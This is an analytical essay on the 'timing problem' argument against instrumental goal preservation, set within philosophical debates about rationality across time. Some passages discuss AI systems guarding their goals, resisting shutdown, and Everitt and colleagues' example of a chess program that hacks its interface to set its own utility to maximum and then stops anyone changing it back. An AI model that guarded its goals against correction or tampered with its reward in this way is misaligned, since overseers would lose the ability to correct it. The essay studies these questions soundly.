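# Rhys Southan's timing problem and the philosophy of rationality over time and preference change

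## The claim that rational agents keep their goals, and the argument against it

The timing problem is an argument about whether a rational agent has to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler presented it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume the contrary. They expect a sufficiently capable machine to defend its goals against change, whatever those goals are, because a machine that loses a goal stops working towards it.

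Philosophers were debating related questions well before anyone asked whether rational machines would keep their goals. They disagree about whether rationality constrains people only at each moment or also across time, so that what a person intended on Monday affects what it is rational for them to do on Tuesday. They also disagree about whether people have reason to protect their current preferences against ones they may develop later.

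### The case for keeping goals

An agent pursues a final goal, or terminal goal, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If someone saves up for a boat in order to sail, and sails for no further reason, sailing is a final goal, and getting the money and the boat are instrumental goals.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some instrumental goals are useful for a great many final goals. If this is right, an observer can predict part of what an agent will pursue without knowing its final goals, as long as the agent is at least minimally competent at choosing means. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the idea's most prominent advocates are the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and one commonly suggested convergent goal is the preservation of final goals.

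Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on that paper, argues for goal preservation by considering self-modification. A system that can rewrite its own software can make changes that affect everything it does afterwards. It would benefit forever from a faster algorithm, but a mistake that altered its goals would do damage forever, as judged by its current goals. The system therefore has good reason to work out what its goals are before it changes its software.

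The next step in the argument comes from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and other agents can exploit such preferences to take its money. A system that examines its own structure has an incentive to remove these flaws, including ones that nobody is exploiting yet. In the limit, Omohundro argues, it will behave as if it maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. All its later conduct then depends on that function. If a malicious arsonist talks a book-loving agent into the goal of burning books, the agent will actively work against its original goal. This is the reason for the advice to "maximize your utility, not some other utility", and for the expectation that AI systems will guard their utility functions.

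Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form. His instrumental convergence thesis is that the attainment of certain instrumental values would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. One of these values is "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to act in the future to realise its present final goals if it still has them then, and this gives it "a present instrumental reason to prevent alterations of its final goals". In symbols, if G is the realisation of the agent's present goal, then ordinarily

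P(G | the agent keeps the goal) > P(G | the agent drops it),

and an agent that wants G should prefer the left-hand side. The reasoning covers final goals only, since a competent agent will revise its subgoals all the time as it learns.

Bostrom considers this motive in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or switch bodies doesn't need this particular copy to keep running, as long as something with the same goals does. Southan and his co-authors attack the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them. They call this claim *instrumental goal preservation*.

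### When an agent would change its goals on purpose

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom thought the tendency had no exceptions. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately alter its final goals:

- *Social signalling.* Potential partners may refuse a bargain with an agent they cannot trust. If they can inspect its goals, the agent can gain by adopting the honouring of its past commitments as a final goal and letting them check.
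- *Social preferences.* Others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may have reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- *Preferences about its own goals.* An agent might have the final goal of becoming the sort of agent that compassion motivates.
- *Storage costs.* Part of a utility function may be expensive to store and unlikely ever to make a difference, in which case the agent may delete it.

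Omohundro also gives the storage case, and a more menacing version of the signalling case, which he credits to Carl Shulman. In that version, an agent adds a preference for costly retribution to its utility function and shows the function to its enemies to deter them. His remaining exception is an odd system whose utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. The best way for that system to maximise its utility is to overwrite the stored function with zero.

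In each of these cases, changing a goal serves the agent's present goals better than keeping it would. These cases are exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals, but they follow from the same reasoning that supports the rule. The timing problem is a more radical challenge because it also applies to an agent that gains nothing by dropping a goal.

Bostrom also discusses a human case that fits the claim less well. Someone deciding to have a child may foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they do not now particularly value their future child or even like children. Such a person seems to knowingly accept a change in their final goals. Bostrom suggests that they may already place a final value on becoming someone who cares about another in this way, or on experiences and a social role that require the change. He may be right, but it is easy to attribute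 such a value after the fact, and many prospective parents may have nothing so definite in mind. If the timing argument is sound, they do not need such a value to avoid being instrumentally irrational.

### Two kinds of rationality

Southan and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between means-rationality and ends-rationality. *Means-rationality* is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and *ends-rationality* is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. A man who wants to count every blade of grass on his lawn, and does so with a good system of grids and tallies, is means-rational. Whether he is also ends-rational depends on whether there is any reason to count grass.

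They hold their opponents to means-rationality, and the orthogonality thesis, which usually accompanies instrumental convergence, justifies this. According to this thesis, which Bostrom defends in the same paper, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A superintelligence might care only about the decimals of pi, or the number of grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for such minds by using "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means.

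Bostrom illustrates the point with Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this preference is irrational. He argues only that the man could still be intelligent, because he could plan impeccably.

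If a defender of goal preservation credited the superintelligence with ends-rationality as well, it would follow trivially that the agent might change its goals. It could examine the goal of counting sand, find no reason for it, and stop. An agent open to reasons about its ends would be unlikely to keep an arbitrary goal forever. So the defender has to argue without assuming ends-rationality, and only means-rationality could rule out dropping the goal.

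The same restriction rules out an appeal to morality, even though an agent that believes killing is wrong may have a reason not to turn itself into a killer. The convergence thesis does not presuppose moral realism (the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks), and Southan holds that arguments for goal preservation therefore cannot presuppose it either. This seems fair to Bostrom, who wanted to draw conclusions about minds with no human-like values.

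### The argument in steps

With numbers attached, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent violates means-rationality at a given time only if it then fails to take a required means to a goal it then has.
2. While the agent still has a goal, abandoning that goal is not a failure of this sort.
3. Once the agent has abandoned the goal, the goal is no longer the agent's, so neglecting the means to it is not a failure of this sort either.
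4. So there is no time at which an agent violates means-rationality by abandoning a goal.
5. Instrumental goal preservation relies on means-rationality alone.
6. So instrumental goal preservation lacks the support it needs.

Few people will dispute the claim about the time after an agent has abandoned a goal. Someone who has given up learning the piano makes no error by not practising. The claim about the time before is much less obvious, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. The paper argues that an agent that still has a goal cannot yet have failed to achieve it by abandoning it. That failure can only come later, when the agent no longer has the goal. On this view, means-rationality permits an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal that it will not have when the failure comes.

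Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. As she gets ready for bed on Monday night, she considers whether to keep this goal, and abandons it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines.

Earlier on Monday evening Ronya has the goal, but there is no cake for her to eat, so she is not failing at anything. On Tuesday there is cake, but she no longer has the goal, so turning the cake down conflicts with nothing she is then trying to do. The remaining moment is on Monday night, when she decides. She still has the goal as she deliberates, and she can see that she will not eat the cake if she gives the goal up. The authors conclude that she is not instrumentally irrational even then, because she has not yet turned down any cake, and when she does, she will not be failing at any goal she still has.

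Suppose we count a failure each time someone offers Ronya cake and she does not eat it. She can expect no failures on Tuesday if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it, so if she wants to minimise failures, she should apparently keep it. Southan answers that the second number is also zero, because she fails only by the standard of a goal she no longer has. On this view, Ronya may look ahead with her present goal in mind, as long as she takes into account that the goal will no longer be hers, and then the uneaten cake does not count against her.

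Southan has conceded that cake is not the best case for this point, but it has one advantage. Because no cake is available on Monday, all Ronya could do for her goal that night was keep it, so no other neglected means can confuse the issue. The conclusion follows easily if rationality requires her only to take the means *or* give up the end (a "wide-scope" requirement). But critics who press the "delay objection" say that she goes wrong on Monday, by giving up the goal.

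### How much the conclusion claims

The authors accept the inequality behind Bostrom's argument. Southan grants that preserving a goal normally makes its achievement more probable, and that doing so can be, and usually is, instrumentally rational. But the authors deny that an agent is irrational if it abandons its goal. They do not predict that an AI will change its goals. Their argument concerns deliberate change, so it does not cover accidental loss of a goal or a machine whose programmers have locked its goal in place. Such a machine keeps its goal because it cannot change it, not because of instrumental reasoning.

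This leaves a gap between the argument and the claim it is meant to refute. Bostrom wrote of a *reason* to prevent changes and of what agents are *likely* to do, and the argument's own definition of instrumental goal preservation concerns what a rational agent will *tend* to do. An agent might have no obligation to keep its goals and still keep them nearly always, because it generally does whatever makes its goals more likely to come about. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias of this kind towards desire preservation even when an agent's desires are random. Getting from "abandoning a goal is not irrational" to "rational agents do not tend to keep their goals for instrumental reasons" requires a further premise connecting what rationality requires with what rational agents do. Bostrom said he concentrated on instrumental rationality because it matters most for working out what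 different systems would do, so he would probably want that premise.

The argument does not affect other reasons for keeping a goal, such as one's own well-being. Southan imagines the last human on earth, who has the goal of holding consistent values, then abandons it and adopts inconsistent ones. This person has not been instrumentally irrational. But if consistency was good for them, their life now goes worse, and they have made a mistake about their own good. An AI that has no well-being cannot make that mistake. The convergence thesis is meant to hold for such an AI too, so its defenders cannot appeal to well-being to defend the general claim.

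There may also be empirical grounds for expecting AI systems to protect their values. People may build them that way because humans are roughly like that, or because nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't protect their values. Southan finds this argument plausible but thinks it works only if a superintelligence resembles the minds we know. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a result that would hold even for a thoroughly alien mind.

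Even with these limits, the argument applies to more than goal preservation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites it among the replies to the argument that instrumental convergence will lead AI systems to resist being switched off. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve itself because, if it is still around later, it can act for its present goal. But this helps only if the agent still has that goal then.

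Southan has said that "the timing problem" is not the best description of the argument. The name comes from an earlier draft that was more about timing. After the journal asked for revisions, a conversation with a supervisor persuaded Southan that timing was not the real issue, and Southan changed the argument but kept the title, worried that a resubmission under a new one might count as a different paper. Southan now directs anyone looking for a weak point in the argument to the question of what it is to have a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and some critics reply that an agent that does not mind losing such an end never really had it as a goal.

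## Whether giving up a goal is itself a failure to take the means

### Marian and the button

Ronya could do nothing for her goal on Monday night except keep it. According to the delay objection, she goes wrong that night by giving it up. The objection is easier to judge when the agent also has other work to do for her goal. One critic, replying online to Southan and colleagues, simplified such a case from their paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half done.

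The timing argument implies that she does nothing wrong on either day, because she works for her goal while she has it and no longer has it when she stops working. The critic replies that she goes wrong on day one, when she decides not to press. She still wants the wall blue then, and she knows it won't be blue unless she goes on wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she decides not to take that means.

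The authors accept that making sure now that one will lack the means later would normally violate means-rationality. Marian would be irrational if she poured away tomorrow's paint while expecting to need it. But they hold that "this is not true when the means in question is the goal itself", because, as they argued in Ronya's case, the failure comes only when the person no longer has the goal.

The critic answers that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, rather than in failing to achieve one's goal. This seems right. A painter who does everything sensible and loses the wall to a rainstorm has failed without being irrational, and one who forgets to buy paint may still succeed because a neighbour gives him some. So it doesn't help Marian that the wall goes unpainted only after she has stopped caring. Her irrationality depends on when she neglects the means, and she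 neglects the button on day one, while she still has the goal.

The argument therefore needs to show that keeping a goal is not among the means that rationality requires. The reason given for this applies too widely. Suppose a dying woman wants her sister to have her house but never gets round to signing the will. The house goes to someone else after her death, when she presumably has no goals at all. If means-rationality permits people to set themselves up to fail at goals they will not have when the failure comes, it permits this too, which is hard to believe. One could answer that she never *abandoned* her goal, whereas Marian lets hers go. That is a real difference, but then the exemption depends on something special about abandonment and not on when the failure occurs. Southan likewise remarks that timing was never the real issue.

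The paper also answers what it calls the goal-first objection. Southan refers critics to the replies to both objections, which use the distinction already applied to Ronya between failing by "the goal" and failing by "her goal". Putting the goal first is understandable, because Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on wanting it to be. Judged by what she wants, a half-painted wall is a failure whatever she feels about it on day two. Southan can grant all of that and still deny that the failure is hers. That denial is plausible if means-rationality is a matter of agents not being at odds with themselves, but much less plausible if it is a matter of getting the world to be as one wants it.

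### Taking the means or dropping the end

Philosophers disagree about what exactly the requirement to take the means requires. Mark Schroeder, in *Instrumental Mythology*, sets two forms of it side by side. If the operator is read as "rationality requires", they are:

- *Wide scope:* rationality requires that (if you have end E, you take means M to E).
- *Narrow scope:* if you have end E, rationality requires that you take means M to E.

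An agent can satisfy the wide-scope requirement either by taking the means or by no longer having the end. The narrow-scope requirement tells anyone who has the end to take the means. (Both concern means that the agent believes to be necessary, since nobody is irrational for passing over one route when another is as good.)

Critics of narrow scope usually worry that it seems to let people create obligations for themselves just by adopting goals. Joseph Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that a murderer can give himself a reason to poison someone merely by making the killing his goal. On the wide-scope reading, the murderer can also comply by giving up the murder. But Raz also holds that people who fail to take the means to their ends are irrational even when the ends are worthless. If that is right, Marian's critic does not have to show that there was any reason to want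 the wall blue.

Marian has the goal on day one, so under narrow scope rationality requires her to press, and she doesn't. The requirement lapses once she no longer has the goal, but by then she has already violated it.

Ronya satisfies the wide-scope requirement, but Marian does not. For Ronya, deciding and giving up the goal are the same event, so she never rejects the means while keeping the goal. Marian decides not to press while she still has the goal and loses it afterwards, so when she decides, she has neither taken the means nor given up the goal.

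Marian's defender could say that the requirement has a deadline. Someone who must pay for a subscription or cancel it by Friday has not defaulted if they have done neither by Wednesday. Similarly, Marian has until the end of day one to press the button or lose the goal, and she does lose it. This is a fair defence of her actions. But a subscriber who on Wednesday firmly intends both to keep the subscription and never to pay for it already has inconsistent intentions. So does Marian if she still intends the wall to be blue but has decided not to do what she knows this requires. She avoids the inconsistency only if deciding not to press the button amounts to giving up the intention there and then. That may be true of most people, but then Marian loses her goal when she makes the decision, and her case is the same as Ronya's.

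Schroeder's discussion of how "ought" transfers from ends to means is also relevant here. If you ought to buy a gallon of milk and the shop has only one brand, you ought to buy that brand, but if it has two, it does not follow that you ought to buy either one in particular. The wide-scope requirement is normally like the two-brand case, since an agent can satisfy it by taking the means or by dropping the end. But an agent that cannot drop the end at the moment of choice is in the one-brand case and has to take the means. So Southan and his co-authors need both the wide-scope reading and an agent that is free to drop the end when it decides.

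A further question is whether dropping the end is a legitimate way to comply at all. Opponents of wide scope object that it treats dropping the end as just as good as taking the means, when it is not. People reason from wanting a blue wall to fetching a ladder, but when they are thinking well, they don't reason from not feeling like fetching a ladder to not wanting a blue wall. The requirement looks even odder if it also lets people comply by giving up the belief that the means is necessary, since Marian could then comply by persuading herself that the button does nothing.

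Defenders of wide scope can say that other norms rule out the bad ways of satisfying the requirement. Norms of evidence forbid Marian to talk herself out of a well-founded belief about the button, and norms about which ends are worth having might forbid her to drop a worthwhile project out of laziness. But the norms about ends belong to ends-rationality, which the defender of instrumental convergence has agreed to do without. An agent with only means-rationality has no norm that makes dropping the end worse than taking the means. The symmetry objection may therefore be a good objection to wide scope as an account of human rationality and still do little to weaken the timing argument.

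### Two ways of scoring the future

Decision theorists would not usually ask whether Marian takes a required means. They would ask which of her options has the higher expected value, and for that they need a rule for scoring futures in which her values differ from her present ones. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_t the values the agent holds at t, and t0 the moment of choice. One critic of the timing argument contrasted two rules:

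- *Fixed scoring:* maximise the sum over time of V_t0(s_t). The agent's present values judge every later moment.
- *Shifting scoring:* maximise the sum over time of V_t(s_t). Each moment is judged by the values the agent holds at that moment.

Suppose Marian now values a finished blue wall on day two at 10 and everything else at 0. If she doesn't press the button, she will wake up on day two wanting to spend the day reading, and will do so without difficulty. She will then value that day at 12 if she has come to love reading and at 6 if she has only come to like it. Day one is worth 0 in every case because the wall is not yet finished.

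| How the future is scored | She presses | She doesn't, and comes to love reading | She doesn't, and comes to like reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifting scoring | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Present values, counted only while she holds them | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of failures in goals held at the time of failing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marian should press under fixed scoring. With shifting scoring, the answer depends on how well the new goal would go, and we have to make the large assumption that her values on different days share a common scale. Shifting scoring also has the notorious consequence that if Marian could choose her new goal, she would do best to pick one that anything would satisfy.

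Only the count of failures produces a tie, and it comes closest to what the authors have in mind. But an agent should not aim to minimise that count, because it would then give up every goal it might not achieve. If there is a one in ten chance that rain will stop the painting, pressing the button brings 0.1 expected failures and not pressing brings none, so by this measure Marian should get rid of the goal.

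A critic suggested that Southan's timing argument must assume an agent that either ignores the future or fails to use its current goal in judging it. Southan rejected both descriptions. As with Ronya, Southan lets the agent look ahead with its current goal but treats failures that come after the goal is gone as irrelevant. Southan claims only that "goal abandonment does not dissatisfy anything". Abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, and Southan does not propose that agents minimise anything.

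The third row of the table gives one way to quantify this, and pressing still scores higher, by 10 to 0. Ignoring the unpainted wall removes a failure from one side of the comparison but leaves the success on the other. Southan can accept this result, since he has said all along that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational. He can add that an agent may decline the better option as long as it neglects no required means. But under expected utility theory in its usual form, it is irrational to choose an option that scores lower by the agent's own utility function. Omohundro argued that advanced systems will come to behave like maximisers of this kind. An answer to him would have to show that instrumental rationality does not require maximisation, and the fact that Marian never fails at a goal she still has does not show that.

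Some critics suspected that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. A paperclip maker might have two possible actions that each produce ten paperclips at the next step, one of which also changes its goal to making cakes. If it cares only about the next step, it has no preference between them. If it cares about its lifetime total of paperclips, it will avoid the change. Looking two steps ahead is normally enough to give it this preference, but not always. For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone could drop the clause about killing and lose nothing, so long as killing would not produce more paperclips at the next step. Southan replies that short-sightedness is irrelevant because the argument does not concern any specific utility function.

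### What happens when agents can rewrite their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and looked for the conditions under which it fails. At each step, their agent chooses an action a_t = (ǎ_t, u_(t+1)), where ǎ_t is what the agent does in the world and u_(t+1) is the utility function it will have next. Choosing u_(t+1) = u_t keeps the goal unchanged, as pressing the button does for Marian. The agent then receives an observation and the cycle repeats. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent sums these utilities over an infinite future, giving less weight to later steps.

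They deliberately overestimate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time, so that if they prove it will leave its goals alone, the proof also covers weaker agents. They consider three kinds of agent.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then, as in shifting scoring. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent modifies itself, because no option scores higher than adopting a utility function that always returns the maximum. They illustrate the danger with a program that is supposed to win at chess through a text interface. The program discovers a bug in the interface that lets it submit a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. After that, it gains nothing by playing chess and only has to stop anyone from changing the setting back.

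An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current utility function but predicts that future as if modifying itself would not affect its later behaviour. It *may* modify itself. In Marian's position, it would expect to finish the wall whether or not it pressed the button, so it would score both options 10 and have no reason to prefer either.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying for a *realistic* agent, which scores the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts what its modified self would do. Such a policy may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting the program to run faster while its behaviour stays much the same. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that an optimal non-modifying policy exists for an agent he defined. The newer result is stronger because it also rules out optimal policies that make damaging changes. Everitt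 and colleagues wanted a safety guarantee because they feared that agents would escape their designers' control by swapping their goals for trivial ones.

The realistic agent does not value keeping its goal for its own sake. The utility functions in the model depend only on what happens in the world, so they cannot penalise self-modification as such. The agent protects its goal because it foresees that a successor with other goals would achieve less of what it wants. Defenders of goal preservation therefore do not have to give the agent a second goal of staying the same.

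One critic told Southan that the timing argument basically restated the theorem about hedonistic agents. Southan, who had not known the paper, replied that his argument is not about hedonistic agents and does not claim that AI systems will modify themselves. He is right, and the theorems do not refute his argument either. They show how an agent will act if it is optimal under a given way of scoring the future, whereas the dispute is about whether an agent that departs from fixed scoring is thereby irrational. But the theorems do make Southan's position somewhat harder to defend. Another critic remarked that every formal description he knew of an agent that does not protect its final goals was strange, and that attempts to describe one that is indifferent to having its goals changed had so far been unsatisfying. The timing argument would be stronger if someone could formally describe a competent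 planner that takes every ordinary means to its ends and is permitted, but not required, to give them up.

### Whether a goal one is content to lose is a goal

Several critics thought the argument went wrong earlier, in its idea of a goal. One said that if an employee tells his boss that finishing a report is one of his goals, but has no desire to finish it, he is closer to lying than to having a goal. On this view, a goal is whatever plays the functional role of a desire, which is to make a system choose the actions it estimates will bring the goal about. A decision to abandon the goal would prevent that outcome, so the same mechanism should block the decision.

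Another critic used the example of Gandhi, who cares about avoiding murder in such a way that he would refuse to be turned into a murderer. A pure egoist cares about his own pleasure in the same way, and would refuse to become more altruistic. The critic called this having a terminal goal and thought an AI could care like this about a vast range of things. He later distinguished the object of a goal, such as destroying buildings, from the way the agent pursues it over time, for instance whether its scoring stays fixed or shifts. The word "goal" covers both, so two agents could share the same object even if only one of them would defend it.

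Southan keeps the broader definition, on which a terminal goal is any goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Some such goals might be "shallow" in the critic's sense, particularly in an agent without pleasure or pain. Since nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like, it would be a mistake to build human-style caring into the definition. Southan does not concede the human cases either. If Ally is an altruist who treats everyone's interests as her own, and Egon wants only to satisfy his, Southan would want an explanation of why either *should* protect their goal, and doubts that any would be convincing.

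Philosophers have defended something close to the critics' view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions the suggestion that part of what it is to intend, desire or act is to be instrumentally rational, or at least to tend that way. If so, a being that never took any steps towards an end would not have that end. But Marian does take steps. She buys the paint and spends a whole day on the wall, and she fails to take just one of the means. To show that she never had the goal, the critics need the stronger claim that having a goal includes a tendency to *keep* it. The critic with the Gandhi example accepted this for some goals but not for all.

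That concession makes the claim of instrumental convergence less general. If only some final goals come with a tendency to protect them, then how many AI systems will protect their goals depends on which kind of system people build. The critic accepted that this was an empirical matter, and he expected people to build systems that protect their goals. If the critics insisted instead that every real goal comes with this tendency, then all agents with goals would by definition tend to protect them, but whether a given machine had any goals in that sense would remain an open question.

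Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, which is more demanding than the talk of shallow goals suggests. Intending that the wall be blue by tomorrow evening means having settled on it, and someone who would just as soon drop the matter overnight does not seem to have settled on anything. Southan agreed in the exchange that this part of the argument needed more work and was already writing another paper about it.

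## Whether rationality makes demands across time

Southan and colleagues find no moment at which abandoning a goal is irrational, and conclude that it is not irrational at all. This conclusion also requires the assumption that an agent cannot be irrational over a period without being irrational at some moment within it, which philosophers dispute. They also disagree about whether there are any diachronic norms, which concern how a person's attitudes at different times should fit together. Synchronic norms concern only how attitudes held at the same time should fit together.

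### Judging each moment on its own

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden describes a physicist called Fickle Frank, who moves through four interpretations of quantum mechanics in a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who disagree about the same interpretations do not. Hedden rejects the natural explanation, which is that people have to keep their own attitudes consistent over time but don't have to agree with one another. He argues that the physicists can rationally disagree because they may have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his beliefs should too. Two physicists with exactly the same evidence would also have to agree.

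Time-slice rationality generalises this diagnosis in two theses:

- *Synchronicity:* what attitudes someone ought to have at a time does not directly depend on their attitudes at other times.
- *Impartiality:* when someone works out what attitudes to have, their beliefs about their own attitudes at other times play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Hedden uses puzzles about personal identity to argue for both. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman, vaporises her and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one duplicate, as both or as neither. But when the duplicate in Los Angeles learns something new, she can decide what to believe from her present evidence, without settling that dispute. A diachronic norm would require her to settle it, because it ties a person's attitudes to their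 own earlier ones.

Synchronicity also follows from a mild form of internalism, the view that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's own perspective. Hedden identifies that perspective with one's present mental state. He borrows a case in which a coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. Anyone who goes by sea arrives with a false memory of having come by the mountains. This traveller goes by the mountains and is sure of it on the way, but once he arrives he should be only 50% confident that he did, because he would have the same memory either way. His earlier knowledge affects what he should believe only through the traces it has left in his mind. Sarah Moss has also defended a time-slice view.

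Hedden's paper is about belief, but *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's review of Hedden's book on the subject, quotes the general claim that all requirements of rationality are synchronic. If that is right, nothing Ronya wanted on Monday can make it irrational for her to refuse cake on Tuesday. Hedden rejects both narrow-scope and wide-scope diachronic norms, so the combination of wanting cake on Monday and refusing it on Tuesday would not be irrational either.

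This helps the timing argument only with the period after the agent has dropped the goal, which few people dispute. An agent's attitudes can still conflict within a single moment. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero imagines a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow, knows that this requires registering, and still does not intend to register as the deadline arrives. The swimmer is incoherent now, regardless of what he wanted yesterday. Brunero allows people some time to adjust their intentions, and lets them put off a decision if they can trust themselves to make it in time. But neither excuse covers someone who has already decided against the means. Marian's critic accuses her of this kind of conflict on day one, and rejecting diachronic norms in general does not answer the accusation.

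Impartiality may even count against Southan and his co-authors. Suppose a colleague will take over Marian's wall on day two, but will lose interest unless Marian presses a button today. She should obviously press it. If Impartiality applies to choosing means as well as to forming beliefs, she should treat her own later self the same way. Her willingness to paint tomorrow is then one more thing the blue wall depends on, like the paint. Southan and his co-authors make an exception for it because by tomorrow the goal will no longer be hers. But if it makes no important difference whether the later person is Marian, it is hard to see why it should matter so much whether the goal is still hers.

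Hedden can explain why rational people's beliefs are fairly stable because he thinks that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs. Nothing comparable would keep final goals stable if, as the orthogonality thesis implies, an intelligent agent could have almost any of them. For people who think that evidence permits several sets of beliefs, Hedden mentions a fallback: at each moment, one should not plan or be disposed to abandon one's present beliefs for others. If this rule applied to goals, Ronya would not be at fault for an unplanned change of mind on Monday night, but an agent that arranged on Monday to lose its goal on Wednesday would be. Hedden prefers his other solution, and a rule about beliefs may not carry over to goals. Still, someone who accepted the fallback for goals could condemn planned abandonment without accepting any diachronic norm.

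### Sticking to an intention

John Broome thinks rationality makes demands across time. Roughly, someone who intends to do something must go on intending it unless they reconsider. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her aunt on Friday, but by Thursday she no longer intends to, even though she hasn't thought about it since. Her attitudes may be coherent on each day, but on Broome's view she has failed to meet a requirement of rationality by losing the intention without reconsidering it.

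Ronya complies with Broome's norm because she deliberates about her goal before giving it up. Marian may not comply, because she considers whether to press the button, not whether to paint the wall, and then her goal disappears overnight. The norm therefore prohibits goals from lapsing but allows people to give them up after thinking about them. Southan and colleagues could accept it, since they defend only deliberate change.

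Michael Bratman's norms of planning are more demanding. People make plans partly to avoid reopening the same questions, and they can coordinate with others, and with themselves, only if their plans are fairly stable. This supports the kind of norm that Paul (2023) summarises in *Rational powers and inaction*, on which people should not reconsider their intentions without good reason, because doing so makes them vulnerable to temptation and less effective. Bratman calls switching between incompatible commitments that one regards as equal or incomparable "brute shuffling". If Ronya gives up cake for no reason, she seems to be doing something similar.

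But what would count as a good reason to give up a final goal? With ordinary plans, the reasons come from a person's other ends. Someone who intends to catch a train to see a friend should reconsider if the friend cancels. A final goal serves no further end, so an agent with only means-rationality would rarely have such a reason to drop one, apart from Bostrom's special cases. Read strictly, the norm would then forbid nearly every abandonment of a final goal. Yet part of the case for the norm is that stability makes people effective, meaning that they achieve the ends they have. If the timing argument is right, an agent does not fall short in this respect when it stops having the end.

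Bratman also appeals to self-governance over time, arguing that someone who keeps dropping their commitments is not really directing their own life. This is a separate reason for stability, and probably a better one for human beings, but it applies only to agents that govern themselves in this way or care about doing so. A defender of instrumental convergence cannot assume that a machine counting grains of sand is such an agent.

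Defining goals in terms of intention puts Southan in a somewhat awkward position, because norms on intentions then apply directly to final goals. They would apply less clearly to a utility function, which an agent might have without deciding on it.

Some diachronic norms would not help to preserve goals. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for a norm of filling in the details of partial plans. This norm would require someone who has decided to visit Lisbon in June to book a flight at some point, but it would no longer apply if they gave up the trip, because they would have no plan left to complete. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, grants that there may be requirements on processes that take time, such as reasoning, but thinks they are compatible with his view if they derive from more fundamental synchronic requirements.

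### Failing over a period without failing at any moment

Sergio Tenenbaum's view most directly challenges the step from "no moment of failure" to "no failure". In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum (2023) argues that instrumental rationality primarily concerns actions that take time, such as baking a cake or writing a book, rather than momentary choices or preferences. These actions have gaps. A baker who turns on the oven, listens to the radio for a while and then measures the flour is baking a cake throughout.

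Suppose the baker enjoys the radio. One more millisecond of listening will never make the difference between an acceptable cake and a ruined one, partly because he has not settled exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. So at any given moment he may keep listening, but if he always does, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that rationality permits the baker to stop at any given moment, even though he would prefer to continue, and requires him to use some of these permissions. If he never does, he is irrational over the afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it. Tenenbaum's nonsupervenience thesis is that an agent's rationality over an interval is not fixed by the agent's rationality at each moment within it.

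If Tenenbaum is right, Southan and colleagues cannot infer that an agent has done nothing wrong merely because there was no bad moment. But this doesn't show that abandoning a goal is wrong. The baker fails because he is still baking a cake all afternoon. If he gives up the cake at three o'clock, he has no unfinished project to neglect after that.

Tenenbaum discusses such an agent. Two cowards, Sticker and Shifter, set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a murderous rabbit is in their way. Sticker keeps the goal and spends the rest of his life taking a few steps towards the rabbit and running back. Shifter decides that she doesn't need the Grail and goes home. Only Sticker violates the principle of taking the means to one's ends, because Shifter gives up the end and the means at the same time. Tenenbaum remarks that "reason does not tell us never to abandon our ends". So he rejects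 the inference that Southan and colleagues need but agrees with them about a case much like Ronya's.

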